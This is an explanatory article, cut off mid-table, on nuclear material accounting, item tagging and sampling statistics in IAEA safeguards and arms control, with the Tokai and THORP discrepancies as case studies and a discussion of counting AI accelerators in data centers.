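# Facility accounting and item tagging: nuclear safeguards, arms control and AI accelerators in data centers

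## Accounts, items and tags: the basic ideas

Facility accounting and item tagging are two ways to check that controlled things, such as plutonium, tanks or missiles, are where their owner has declared them to be. In facility accounting, an inspector checks a site's records of what came in and what went out, then counts or measures what remains. Item tagging gives each object a unique mark, so that an inspector who finds the object anywhere can look it up. Both methods were developed for nuclear material and weapons. More recently, people who want governments to track or limit AI computing have taken an interest in them, because AI chips are also valuable, numerous and easy to move.

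Suppose a host declares to an inspector that a site holds 100,000 controlled objects. She can balance the site's books, or she can set up a way to recognize each object. Balancing the books takes less work. It requires a trustworthy record of deliveries and removals, an occasional count, and some assurance that nothing left unnoticed between counts. To make each object recognizable, somebody must mark all 100,000, keep a register of the marks and read them again at later inspections, and the owner may dislike what the register reveals about his business. The extra work is useful mostly when objects travel or when somebody might replace a real one with a look-alike. How useful it is depends on what the inspector is trying to find out.

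### Balancing the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not turn the material there into weapons. Its inspectors work mainly by accounting, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) starts from the *accounting area*, which it calls a material balance area. This is a bounded place for which the operator records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains. The operator must be able to determine how much material each transfer carries across the boundary, and how much is inside whenever the inspectors need to know. The boundary need not follow the walls of a building. A large plant may contain several areas, while one catch-all area may cover many small users across a country. A state may also ask for a separate area around a process step that involves trade secrets.

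Each area has a *book inventory*, which is what should be present according to the records. It equals the last count, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. The *physical inventory* is what people find when they count or measure. If the last count at the inspector's site found 98,000 objects, and the records since then list 5,000 arrivals and 3,000 departures, the book inventory is 100,000. If she then counts 99,990, the missing ten are *material unaccounted for*, a term that covers any gap between the two figures, whether it comes from theft, a clerical error or a bad measurement.

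A gap between the records and the material on hand means different things for items and for bulk material. An *item* is a discrete object that can be counted, such as a drum or a fuel assembly (the bundle of rods that goes into a reactor). *Bulk material* is liquid, powder or gas, which has to be measured, and no measurement is exact. For items the gap should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a sign of a problem to investigate. For bulk material the agency expects a gap, and it is hard to tell theft from measurement error, most of all in plants that process plutonium.

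The IAEA classes a large number of fuel pellets as bulk material when nobody identifies them individually for the accounts, even though pellets are solid and can be counted. The same reasoning applies to the 100,000 objects. An operator who keeps them loose in bins and records them by weight has in effect turned items into bulk material, and his books will carry the errors of a bulk account.

Inspectors seldom check everything, so they decide beforehand on the smallest loss they want to be able to catch, called the *goal quantity*. The IAEA's version, the significant quantity, is 8 kg for plutonium, the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. *Detection probability* is the chance that a given inspection plan finds a loss of the goal quantity. A smaller goal quantity requires more checking to reach the same detection probability. A random check of 300 boxes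 out of 100,000 has about a 95 percent chance of finding an empty one if 1,000 are empty, but only about a 3 percent chance if ten are.

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or two or three for each, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a study of the inspection provisions in 33 arms-control treaties. Seals and cameras cover much of the time between visits. A *seal* is a device that shows whether anyone has opened a container, door or rack since an inspector applied it. *Containment and surveillance* is the general name for walls, seals, cameras and similar means of showing that nothing has moved between inspections. They preserve *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken evidence that nobody has moved, changed or replaced an item since an inspector verified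 it, so inspectors do not have to measure it again. A broken seal does not prove theft, because it may have broken by accident, and the IAEA resolves such alarms by checking the material again.

### Recognizing an object

An *identifier* is a number or mark that distinguishes one item from all others, such as a serial number on a casing. A serial number is adequate when nobody has a motive to cheat, but a cheater can stamp the same number on a second object, invent a number that fits the series, or move the plate to another item. A *tag* is an identifier designed so that nobody can copy it, fake it or move it to another item without leaving evidence that an inspector can find. IAEA seals need tags too, because a thief might try to replace a seal with a copy. Each of the agency's non-electronic seals has a unique number, but the number is easy to reproduce. Inspectors therefore also identify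 the seal by patterns or markings in its body, which serve as its tag.

Identifiers also differ in how far they reach. In the IAEA's accounts two batches in one accounting area may not have the same identifier at the same time. The rule does not extend to a batch in some other area, and an operator may rename a batch as long as he reports the change. That is sufficient for the books. It would be of little use to a border guard who found a drum in a truck. A tag has to work there too, which means a single register for all sites and a mark that stays with the object for life. (The agency's reporting code does contain the word "tagged", but it means only that a batch's figures come from an earlier measurement at the same place.)

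### Three questions

Facility accounting directly checks whether the declared stock is still present, and tags add less than one might expect. If thieves have taken 500 of 100,000 tagged objects, the remaining 99,500 all carry genuine tags. The inspector will notice the loss only if she counts the objects or compares every tag she reads with the whole register, which is also accounting. Tags do help if the operator has replaced the missing objects with dummies, because a count of boxes will be correct even if some are empty. But she can also look for dummies by opening or measuring some of the boxes. At sites that hold only items, the IAEA counts and identifies the items, takes measurements, and checks that the items are intact.

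**Is this object one of those declared?** A total can't answer this question. If a customs officer in another country finds an object of the controlled type, the books at the site may still balance, either because the object left lawfully or because its owner never entered it. If the object has a tag, the officer can check it against the register. The question became pressing with treaties that cap numbers of weapons, because a *treaty-limited item*, meaning a weapon or other object whose number a treaty caps, often moves about in ordinary use. If inspectors count tanks at one base on Monday and at another on Thursday, the owner may have moved some of them between the bases, so that they are counted twice. An owner who has too many tanks can blame the excess on this *double counting*. Tags remove that excuse, an argument that developed in plans to limit tanks in Europe.

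**Are there objects nobody declared?** Neither accounts nor tags can answer this by themselves. Even a perfect account covers only the places it includes, and tagging every declared object doesn't reveal undeclared ones. IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites until undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared places in some states that had already accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 1993 the agency began a program to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model protocol that widened what states must report. Inspectors now also wipe surfaces with clean cloths, which laboratories search for traces of material that should not be there.

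Whether an inspector may ask about undeclared objects depends on the legal agreement. The IAEA inspects states under safeguards agreements that they have accepted. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. Under these comprehensive agreements, inspectors look for undeclared material anywhere in the country as well as for losses at declared sites. An item-specific agreement covers only the materials, equipment or plants it names. The agency checks that nobody has diverted or misused them, and it has no mandate to search the rest of the country.

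The United States and Russia have tried to make the search easier by restricting where weapons may be kept. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a December 2011 report on the START treaties that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, describes restrictions that negotiators can add to a cap to make compliance easier to check. One is a requirement to keep all the restricted weapons at specified places. A single missile found elsewhere is then a violation, and nobody has to show that the total is too high. Similarly, if every lawful object must carry a tag, a single untagged object is a violation. Somebody still has to find the missile or untagged object, by satellite, on inspection or by luck. According to the report, no such regime removes all doubt, and the final decision about a suspected violation is political.

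### AI accelerators and why some people want them counted

An *AI accelerator* is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, are the best known, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Technicians mount accelerators on boards inside servers and stack the servers in *racks*, steel cabinets with shared power, cooling and network connections. Nvidia's denser designs put 72 GPUs in one rack, so 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. In nuclear safeguards terms, accelerators are items, provided the operator records them individually.

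A *hyperscaler* is a company that runs very large data centers for cloud computing, such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Hyperscalers buy accelerators on the market and also design *in-house accelerators*, such as Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia, for their own data centers and not for general sale. Customers may rent time on an in-house accelerator without taking delivery of one, so an inspector has no buyer's records to compare with the company's. Some accelerators also support *attestation*, in which the chip proves its identity or state with a signature made from a secret key held inside it. If nobody can extract the key, the signature could serve as a tag.

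Smuggling is the most immediate reason to track where accelerators are. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and other countries. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that large-scale smuggling is undermining those controls and assesses ways for regulators to verify a chip's location.

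Other people want a count because they want AI to advance more slowly. Developers need very large numbers of accelerators to train the most capable models, and accelerators, unlike software, can't be copied over a network. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a forum post for newcomers, that a slowdown by one country alone would not work, and surveys ways to check a joint one. The post cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. Several heads of AI companies have also called for a slower pace or endorsed the idea, but Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had stopped short of helping with the details.

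Even a correct count of accelerators would not show how they are used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same GPU cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. An inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, but one who finds 100,000 accelerators has nothing to compare that number with unless an agreement caps or registers them.

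As of late November 2026 no treaty provides such a number. In June, Andersson Sundén and colleagues asked what inspections an AI treaty would need, but set aside whether the United States and China could ever agree on one. Diplomats spent the autumn on other matters. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A few days earlier, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on AI supply chains that promises joint action against theft and smuggling, but China did not sign it. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement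 to continue discussions for two years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A UN committee approved a draft resolution on the organization's own role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) attributed the split to disagreement over how far the UN should be involved.

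On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule that requires a license for advanced chips bound for any data center in the world that would give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals the output of about 750 H100 chips and applies to single data centers and to linked ones taken together, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule thus defines the unit and the boundary of the area, which every accounting system needs, and its unit is computing power rather than chips. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. That would give the Malaysian government a list of arrivals, but an account also requires a record of departures and a count of what remains.

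## Plutonium in a reprocessing plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies that arrive and the containers of product that leave. In between, the plutonium is in solution, inside tanks and pipes that people can hardly reach because of the radiation. Inspectors have to measure it there, and in a large plant the measurement errors add up to far more plutonium than a bomb requires.

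### Where the measurements take place

ATOMICA (2006), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, divides a reprocessing plant into three areas for inspection. The first covers the fuel from its arrival to its dissolution. Inspectors count the assemblies, rely on seals and cameras, and check the measurement of the solution as it leaves. In the second, where chemical separation takes place, they sample and analyze both the plutonium flowing through and the plutonium that stays in the vessels. The third is the product stores, where they count containers and again use seals and cameras. Because the plant runs day and night, IAEA inspectors stay on site while it is processing fuel.

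The inspectors' main measuring point is a tank near the front of the plant. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, described the one at THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield in England. Machines cut the fuel rods into small pieces, nitric acid dissolves the fuel, and a centrifuge removes the remaining bits of metal. The liquid then fills one of two accountancy tanks of 23 cubic metres each. Staff stir the tank so that a sample will represent the whole, weigh the contents, and send the sample to a laboratory. Multiplying the amount of liquid by its plutonium concentration gives the plutonium in the tank. If the liquid that later leaked at THORP is typical, a full tank holds about 44 kg of plutonium, more than five goal quantities of 8 kg.

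The plutonium is first measured in this tank. Before that, the reactor operator only calculates how much the fuel should contain, based on how it burned. The gap between the calculated amount and the amount measured in the tank is called the *shipper/receiver difference*. It would include any plutonium removed before the fuel reached the tank, along with any error in the operator's calculation.

### The balance and its errors

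For the separation area, the operator works out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium in its vessels and receives 8,000 kg in dissolved fuel. It sends out 7,850 kg as product and 90 kg in waste. At the end of the year, staff flush out the equipment, measure what is there and find 340 kg. The book inventory is 360 kg, so 20 kg is unaccounted for. That is two and a half goal quantities, but some of it may be stuck to pipes and filters, and measurement error may explain the rest. The difference can also be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

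To judge the 20 kg, an inspector needs to know how large an innocent gap is likely to be. The usual yardstick is the *standard deviation*, written σ. If the errors follow the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of innocent gaps will be smaller than one σ and about 95 percent smaller than two. When the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, their squares add:

σ²(balance) = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing stock)

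The total error in each term depends heavily on whether the individual measurement errors cancel. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, so they partly cancel. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated tank, are the same each time, so they add up. The example's 8,000 kg would fill the THORP-sized tank about 180 times. If each filling had a random error of 1 percent, or 0.44 kg, the total error would grow only with the square root of the number of fillings, to about 6 kg. If a bad calibration made every reading 1 percent too high, the total error would be 80 kg, and repeating the measurements wouldn't reduce it. An operator can find part of a systematic error by measuring standards of known content, but some unknown bias remains.

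The IAEA publishes the relative errors it expects when a plant closes its material balance. It set these figures in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation.

| Type of plant or store | Expected error (σ) |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% |
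| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

At 1.0 percent, a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year has a standard deviation of 80 kg, ten times the goal quantity, so the 20 kg in the example is an ordinary result. An enrichment plant is easier to check because the measurements are better and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. The goal quantity there is 75 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If 10 tonnes of uranium-235 passed through the plant in a year, the standard deviation would be 20 kg, about a quarter of the goal quantity.

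### How large a loss the balance can detect

An inspector has to choose how large a gap will trigger an alarm. If she accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the threshold for the 8-tonne plant is 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645σ larger, which brings it to about 3.3σ, or some 260 kg (33 goal quantities). A loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6. False alarms are serious accusations, and the IAEA mentions 1 percent as a typical limit. With that limit, the loss that can be detected with 95 percent probability rises to nearly 320 kg.

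The same percentage error amounts to fewer kilograms in a smaller plant. Japan's Tokai plant separated only 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*. One percent of that is 2.6 kg, so a yearly balance could detect a loss of about 8.5 kg with the same probabilities, which is close to the IAEA's goal. Japan was then preparing to open a much larger plant at Rokkasho. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) claimed that Rokkasho could produce up to 8,000 kg a year and that safeguards there would miss the theft of tens of kilograms. The arithmetic supports the claim about theft if the balance is considered alone.

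In reply to such criticism, the Japanese government pointed out that the balance isn't the only safeguard. A camera or a seal can reveal that somebody has opened a route out of the process area, however little plutonium went through it. But the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats accounting as the fundamental measure and containment and surveillance as complementary to it. If the complementary measures have to detect every loss between 8 and 260 kg, safeguards depend more on them than on accounting.

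### What more frequent balances change

A yearly balance may also come too late. The IAEA estimates that a state with tested factories ready would need one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into metal bomb components, or seven to ten days if it started from plutonium metal. Plutonium still inside spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. A theft of separated plutonium in January could therefore yield bomb components in February, long before the year's account closed.

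Drawing up a balance every month instead of every year makes smaller sudden losses detectable at the 8-tonne plant, but how much smaller depends on whether the errors are systematic or independent from month to month. If the yearly 80 kg is entirely systematic, each month's share is 6.7 kg, and the inspector could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg with 95 percent probability. If the errors are independent, σ for one month is 80 kg divided by the square root of 12, or 23 kg, and the detectable loss is about 76 kg. In this case, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month adds up to a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year. To bring that back to 5 percent, the inspector must raise her threshold, which raises the detectable loss to about 99 kg. All these figures leave out the error in measuring what is in the vessels at the end of each month, so the real ones would be higher.

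Monthly balances are therefore better at catching a large, sudden theft, and they catch it sooner. They are much less effective against slow removal. A thief who wants 8 kg in a year needs to take only 0.7 kg a month, which is far below any of these thresholds. Adding up the twelve balances doesn't solve this, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. Those figures cancel, leaving the yearly balance with its error of 80 kg.

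Accounting over a longer period does not necessarily settle the matter either. CNIC noted that yearly gaps below 8 kg can add up to more than that over several years. In the 8-tonne plant, thefts of 8 kg a year would total 80 kg after ten years. But if the measurement error were a constant bias, it would also grow tenfold, to 800 kg.

### Concealment

The IAEA has to allow for the possibility that the operator, who writes the records, is helping to remove the material. Its glossary describes the methods in general terms. In *diversion into MUF* (material unaccounted for), the operator takes plutonium without falsifying anything and lets the loss appear in the balance, hoping it will pass for measurement error. This becomes easier as σ grows, whether because the plant is large or its measurements are poor.

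An operator can also falsify the accounts so that no gap appears, by understating what came in or overstating what went out as waste and discards. The IAEA calls such entries *MUF tuners* if nobody has verified them, because the operator can use them to set the gap to any value. Waste is hard to check because it is hard to measure. At the 25 percent error in the table, the 90 kg in the example's waste is uncertain by more than 22 kg, nearly three times the goal quantity of 8 kg, so an inspector who measured it could not show that a declaration was wrong by 8 kg.

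The agency relies on its own measurements to detect false records. Inspectors measure a random sample of the containers and tanks, compare the results with the operator's figures and extrapolate the differences to the whole stock. They can then work out an independent balance. If the operator's books balance but the inspectors' figures show 100 kg missing, the records are wrong. Inspectors also track the gaps, discards and corrections over time. But their instruments have errors too, which limit what the comparison can reveal.

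### Tokai: a stream that bypassed the tank

The best-known discrepancy in Japan also centered on waste, but there the operator had recorded too little of it rather than too much. In January 2003 the government announced that the Tokai plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). By then the plant had processed about 1,000 tonnes of fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). The shortfall was about 3 percent of the plutonium extracted, or 26 goal quantities.

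The 206 kg was the shipper/receiver difference accumulated from 1977 to September 2002. In April 2003, Japan's science ministry, MEXT, explained most of it in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, a report on improvements to the plant's accounting. The largest part, 106 kg, had stayed in undissolved residue on the filters. When staff washed the filters, it flowed to the high-level waste tanks without passing through the input accountancy tank. Another 29 kg had decayed before it reached the input tank, in years when the accounts made no allowance for decay. A further 12 kg had stuck to the *hulls*, the cut pieces of metal tube that had held the fuel. That left 59 kg, about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed.

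Independent sampling had exposed the problem with the waste. The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977, but it did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the waste tanks until 1996, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The results reached the Japanese authorities in 1998 and differed from the operator's declarations. Better analysis eventually put the plutonium in the tanks at about 94 kg, with another 17 kg already in glass blocks. Only about 4 kg of this had come through the input tank.

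The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg reasonable in view of measurement and calculation errors, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. How reassuring that is depends again on whether the error was constant or varied independently from year to year. A constant 1 percent error in the accounts would have produced a gap of 69 kg, so 59 kg would be unremarkable. If the 1 percent errors had been independent from year to year, most of the error would have cancelled over 25 years, leaving a standard deviation of about 14 kg, and 59 kg would be four times that. A constant error is plausible because the difference starts from the reactor operators' calculations, and a flaw in a computer program can push the figure for every assembly in the same direction.

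Even so, 59 kg is seven goal quantities, and this kind of calculation cannot rule out theft. The finding that nobody had diverted plutonium also relied on seals, cameras, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits to look for undeclared activities. The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long.

### THORP: a loss that the accounts revealed

At THORP the plutonium really had left the measured path. One of the accountancy tanks hung from the ceiling without the restraints that should have stopped it moving sideways. After about 800,000 cycles of vibration over 11 years, a feed pipe cracked where it entered the tank. The leak probably began in July 2004 and became much worse on 15 January 2005. On 20 April a camera inspection found 83 cubic metres of liquid on the floor of the sealed concrete cell. It contained about 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty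 goal quantities, according to the Health and Safety Executive's findings as summarized in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. The operator had earlier estimated 19 tonnes of uranium. None of the liquid had escaped the cell, but the leak had gone unnoticed for at least eight months.

The accounts had contained signs of it from the start. THORP processed fuel in campaigns and calculated a shipper/receiver difference for each, normally within 0.45 percent either way. Around August 2004 one campaign came out at 0.59 percent, which the operator's board of inquiry called a possible early sign, though only in hindsight. The next campaign ended on 29 January 2005, but staff did not receive its result, a loss of 3 percent, until 17 March, nearly seven weeks later.

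An independent check confirmed the figure, but the staff blamed the complexity of the calculation. The first figures for the following campaign showed no significant loss, which seemed to support their explanation, and the plant kept running. Final results in mid-April then showed differences of 3.9 and 9 percent. Until then, managers had not known about the accountants' concerns. On 15 April they requested a camera inspection with priority over production, but the request no longer seemed urgent by the time it reached the shift team, and the plant did not shut down until 19 April.

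THORP's accounts did detect the loss of plutonium, and because the cell had no working gauge, they eventually led people to investigate. But this took months, and the staff had a ready alternative explanation for every figure. Everyone the board interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error rather than a leak. People grow used to explaining gaps away in a plant where the balance never comes to exactly zero, and the same habit would have helped a thief.

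### Closer monitoring

Both plants improved their measurements. For Tokai, the operator and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States developed a monitor that detects neutrons from plutonium on the hulls. The ministry promised to apply the lessons at Rokkasho. JAEA, the agency that now runs Tokai, describes the plant as in decommissioning, with no more plutonium to recover (JAEA, 2021). At Sellafield, safety inspectors served two notices that required reliable leak detection and clear instructions for sampling the *sumps*, the pits in the cell floor where spilled liquid collects. A court later fined the operator £500,000 plus costs, according to Modern Power Systems. To restart the plant, the operator preferred to bypass the broken tank and do the accounting in storage tanks later in the process.

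The IAEA addresses the problem of large plants with *near-real-time accounting*. The operator keeps detailed records of stocks and movements, each with its measurement error, and the agency can see them almost at once. The agency can then close balances much more often than once a year, without waiting for the plant to stop and flush its equipment. Where nobody can measure the plutonium inside a vessel, the operator has to estimate it by a documented method and state the uncertainty. Frequent balances have the same gains and limits as in the monthly example, and the estimates add further error. Early figures can also mislead. At THORP, the provisional result for the last campaign did not indicate the 9 percent in the final one.

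Continuous monitoring tracks levels, temperatures and flows, so operators can notice a possible loss before the next balance. An unexplained change may point to a loss even when the size of the loss is uncertain. THORP had such equipment, though the operator had installed it for safety. On 15 January, the day the pipe gave way, the sump gauge reading rose by 8 cm and the cell became 3°C warmer. The accounts did not show a clear loss until two months later. But the gauge had given over 100 doubtful low-level alarms in eight months, and it later stuck. When technicians reset it, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. Laboratory tests had also found uranium in sump samples in August, November and February, and nobody acted on the results. Continuous monitoring could have cut the delay from months to hours or days if people had maintained the instruments and believed the readings.

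Identifiers would not have helped at either plant. A fuel assembly can carry a number until the shears cut it up, but its plutonium then ends up in the same liquid as plutonium from other assemblies. The accounts give each tankful a batch number, but once the tank empties into a storage vessel that already holds liquid, that number exists only in the books, and no one can tag the solution itself. Identifiers become useful again in the product store, where an inspector can use them to tell which container she is looking at, but she still has to measure the contents to know how much plutonium is inside.

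## Fuel assemblies at a nuclear power reactor

Staff at a power reactor keep each fuel assembly intact while they move, use and store it, whereas a reprocessing plant turns fuel into a liquid. The IAEA calls a power reactor an *item facility* because all its nuclear material is in countable objects that nobody alters during their stay. Among nuclear sites, it is the closest parallel to a data center, where staff also install numbered objects, run them for some years and remove them whole.

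Accounting for items takes far less inspection than accounting for liquids. Under the comprehensive agreements, the IAEA may spend at most 50 person-days a year on routine inspections of a reactor. For plants that handle plutonium, the limit rises with the square root of the amount. A reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would have a limit of about 2,700 person-days.

### From delivery to cask

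Suppose an inspector's last count found 150 assemblies in a reactor's core and 470 used ones in the cooling pool. Since then the operator has received 50 fresh assemblies and sent away 20 old ones, so the book inventory is 650. During refuelling, the operator also moved 50 assemblies from the core to the pool to make room for the fresh ones, but this does not change the total.

Each assembly has a number. The International Organization for Standardization's *Identification of fuel assemblies for nuclear power reactors* (2019) sets rules for the number's characters and their order, but also lets plants keep using older American and German systems. A draft revision, ISO (2026), provides for the assembly to carry the number throughout its life. The number is an identifier, not a tag, because anyone who can build a dummy assembly can engrave a real assembly's number on it.

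When a fresh assembly arrives, the operator checks its number against the shipping papers and records it in the accounts. The amount of uranium recorded is the figure from the factory that made the assembly, and the accounts have a code for material measured elsewhere. The IAEA matches the sender's report with the receiver's and twice a year informs states of the results, asking for more information where needed. At the reactor, inspectors count the fresh assemblies, read their numbers and measure the radiation from some of them to confirm that they contain uranium.

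The operator must also keep a map of the core and the pool, recording where each assembly is at any time. Inspectors can compare the map with the core when the reactor is open for refuelling, and can seal the core after the operator closes the reactor. Many reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, and in a year without refuelling, inspectors check everything except the core. They accept the operator's list of what is inside, which is based on the last loading, and verify it by eye and with instruments at the next opening. The seal also makes it harder for the operator to secretly add extra uranium to the core to produce unrecorded plutonium.

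As the reactor runs, it consumes uranium-235 and produces plutonium. The operator records both changes using calculations like those for Tokai's fuel, so an account can have the right number of assemblies even if its plutonium figure is wrong by a percent or so.

Some reactors refuel while running, using much smaller fuel bundles, so inspectors have no refueling shutdown during which to check the core. At these reactors, the IAEA installs radiation detectors near the core to record each discharge, and others to count the bundles on their way to the pool.

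Used assemblies are so radioactive that the water around them glows blue, an effect called *Cerenkov radiation*. An inspector standing above the pool, directly over an assembly, can use a light-amplifying viewer to tell irradiated fuel from an object that is not fuel. The check is quick and does not require moving the assembly. Combined with counting the assemblies and reading their numbers, it is hard for a thief to defeat, because a steel dummy with the right number would not glow.

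After assemblies have spent some years in the pool, the operator may move them into a *cask*, a thick-walled container for transport or dry storage. This is the last easy chance to look at them, so inspectors want to verify the contents before the lid goes on and then seal it. They can also run a seal from a storage container to an immovable object nearby. If that seal is intact, nobody has lifted the container, so inspectors don't have to lift it to examine its underside. If the operator intends to weld a container shut, an IAEA computer system can compare the operator's declarations with data from the agency's own equipment and signal that they match before the welding starts. When the cask leaves, the operator deducts its 20 assemblies from the books and the receiving site adds them to its own.

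### When the count does not match

Material unaccounted for should be zero at a reactor because the operator values each assembly at the figure already in the books. Even a bad calculation of an assembly's plutonium therefore cannot create a gap while the assembly is still there. A gap appears only if an assembly is missing, if there is an extra one, or if somebody has made a wrong entry. An inspector at a reprocessing plant has to judge whether measurement error could explain a gap of, say, 20 kg, but measurement error cannot explain a missing assembly at a reactor.

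If the inspector in the example counts 649 assemblies instead of 650, she can identify the missing one by comparing the numbers she has read with the operator's list. The operating records show its last known position. The most likely explanations are routine. The cask may have taken away 21 assemblies instead of 20, in which case the receiving site has one too many. Or technicians may have taken a damaged assembly apart, leaving its rods in a separate container that needs its own entry. A correction in the accounts has to identify the entry it replaces, so that a later inspector can follow what happened.

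Checking identification numbers also reveals substitutions that a count would miss. If an assembly is missing and the operator has borrowed another from a sister plant for the day, the count is still 650, but one number will not match the records unless somebody has altered the borrowed assembly's number. The IAEA guards against borrowing by inspecting similar plants at about the same time, a precaution that later arms-control negotiators also needed.

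If nobody can find the assembly, the case is no longer routine. The accounts have a category for accidental loss and theft, but an entry there does not settle the matter. If the agency considers the state's explanations inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which can include places it does not routinely visit. It must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to enter the additional places.

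### How many assemblies to measure

An inspector can count all 500 assemblies in the pool after refuelling. Measuring them all takes longer, so she measures a random sample to check for dummies. The size of the sample depends on how many assemblies a thief would have to replace with dummies to obtain the goal quantity of 8 kg of plutonium. A spent assembly of a common type contains roughly 4.5 kg, so the thief would need two.

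Let N be the number of assemblies, D the number that must be false for the loss to reach the goal quantity, and β the chance of missing the loss that the inspector is willing to accept. If she checks n assemblies at random, any particular one escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All D false ones escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula, with the result rounded up:

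n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

With N = 500 and D = 2, a 50 percent chance of detection means β = 0.5. The square root of 0.5 is 0.707, so n is 500 × 0.293, or 147 assemblies. For a 90 percent chance, β is 0.1, its square root is 0.316, and n is 500 × 0.684, or 342. The IAEA calls 50 and 90 percent its medium and high verification levels. Its low level, 20 percent, would require 53 checks. The formula is a close approximation. The exact chances of detection are 50.2 percent for 147 checks and 90.1 percent for 342.

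Two dummies are easy to miss among 500 assemblies, so the inspector has to sample more than two thirds of the pool to be 90 percent sure of finding at least one. If the thief needed ten assemblies, 103 checks would give the same assurance, and if he needed 50, 23 would be enough.

Reactors that refuel while running use small fuel bundles, so a thief would have to take many of them to get a useful amount of plutonium, which makes the theft easier to detect. Suppose a site stores 50,000 bundles, each containing 0.08 kg of plutonium, and a thief would have to take 100. An inspector would need to check 1,139 bundles, a little over 2 percent, for a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft.

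Fresh fuel falls between the two cases. An assembly might contain 20 kg of uranium-235, so a thief would have to take four to reach the goal quantity of 75 kg. For the 50 fresh assemblies in the example, checking eight gives a 50 percent chance of detecting the theft, and checking 22 gives a 90 percent chance.

The thief faces a 50 percent chance of detection at each inspection for as long as the dummies stay in the pool, so two separate random samples of 147 would find at least one dummy with a probability of 75 percent. But the formula assumes that the instrument recognizes every dummy it checks. If it recognizes only 80 percent of them, 342 checks give a detection probability of about 80 percent instead of 90.

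### Dummies, missing rods and small shortfalls

A thief could take a few rods from each of many assemblies, leaving every assembly in place with its number and a convincing glow. The IAEA distinguishes three levels of defect. In a *gross defect*, all or most of an item's declared material is missing, in a *partial defect* some fraction of it, and in a *bias defect* only a small fraction. The smaller the share the thief takes from each assembly, the more assemblies he has to tamper with, so the inspector can check fewer of them but needs a better instrument.

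The table applies the sampling formula to a theft of 8 kg of plutonium from 500 assemblies with 4.5 kg each.

| What the thief takes from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Checks for a 90% chance | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
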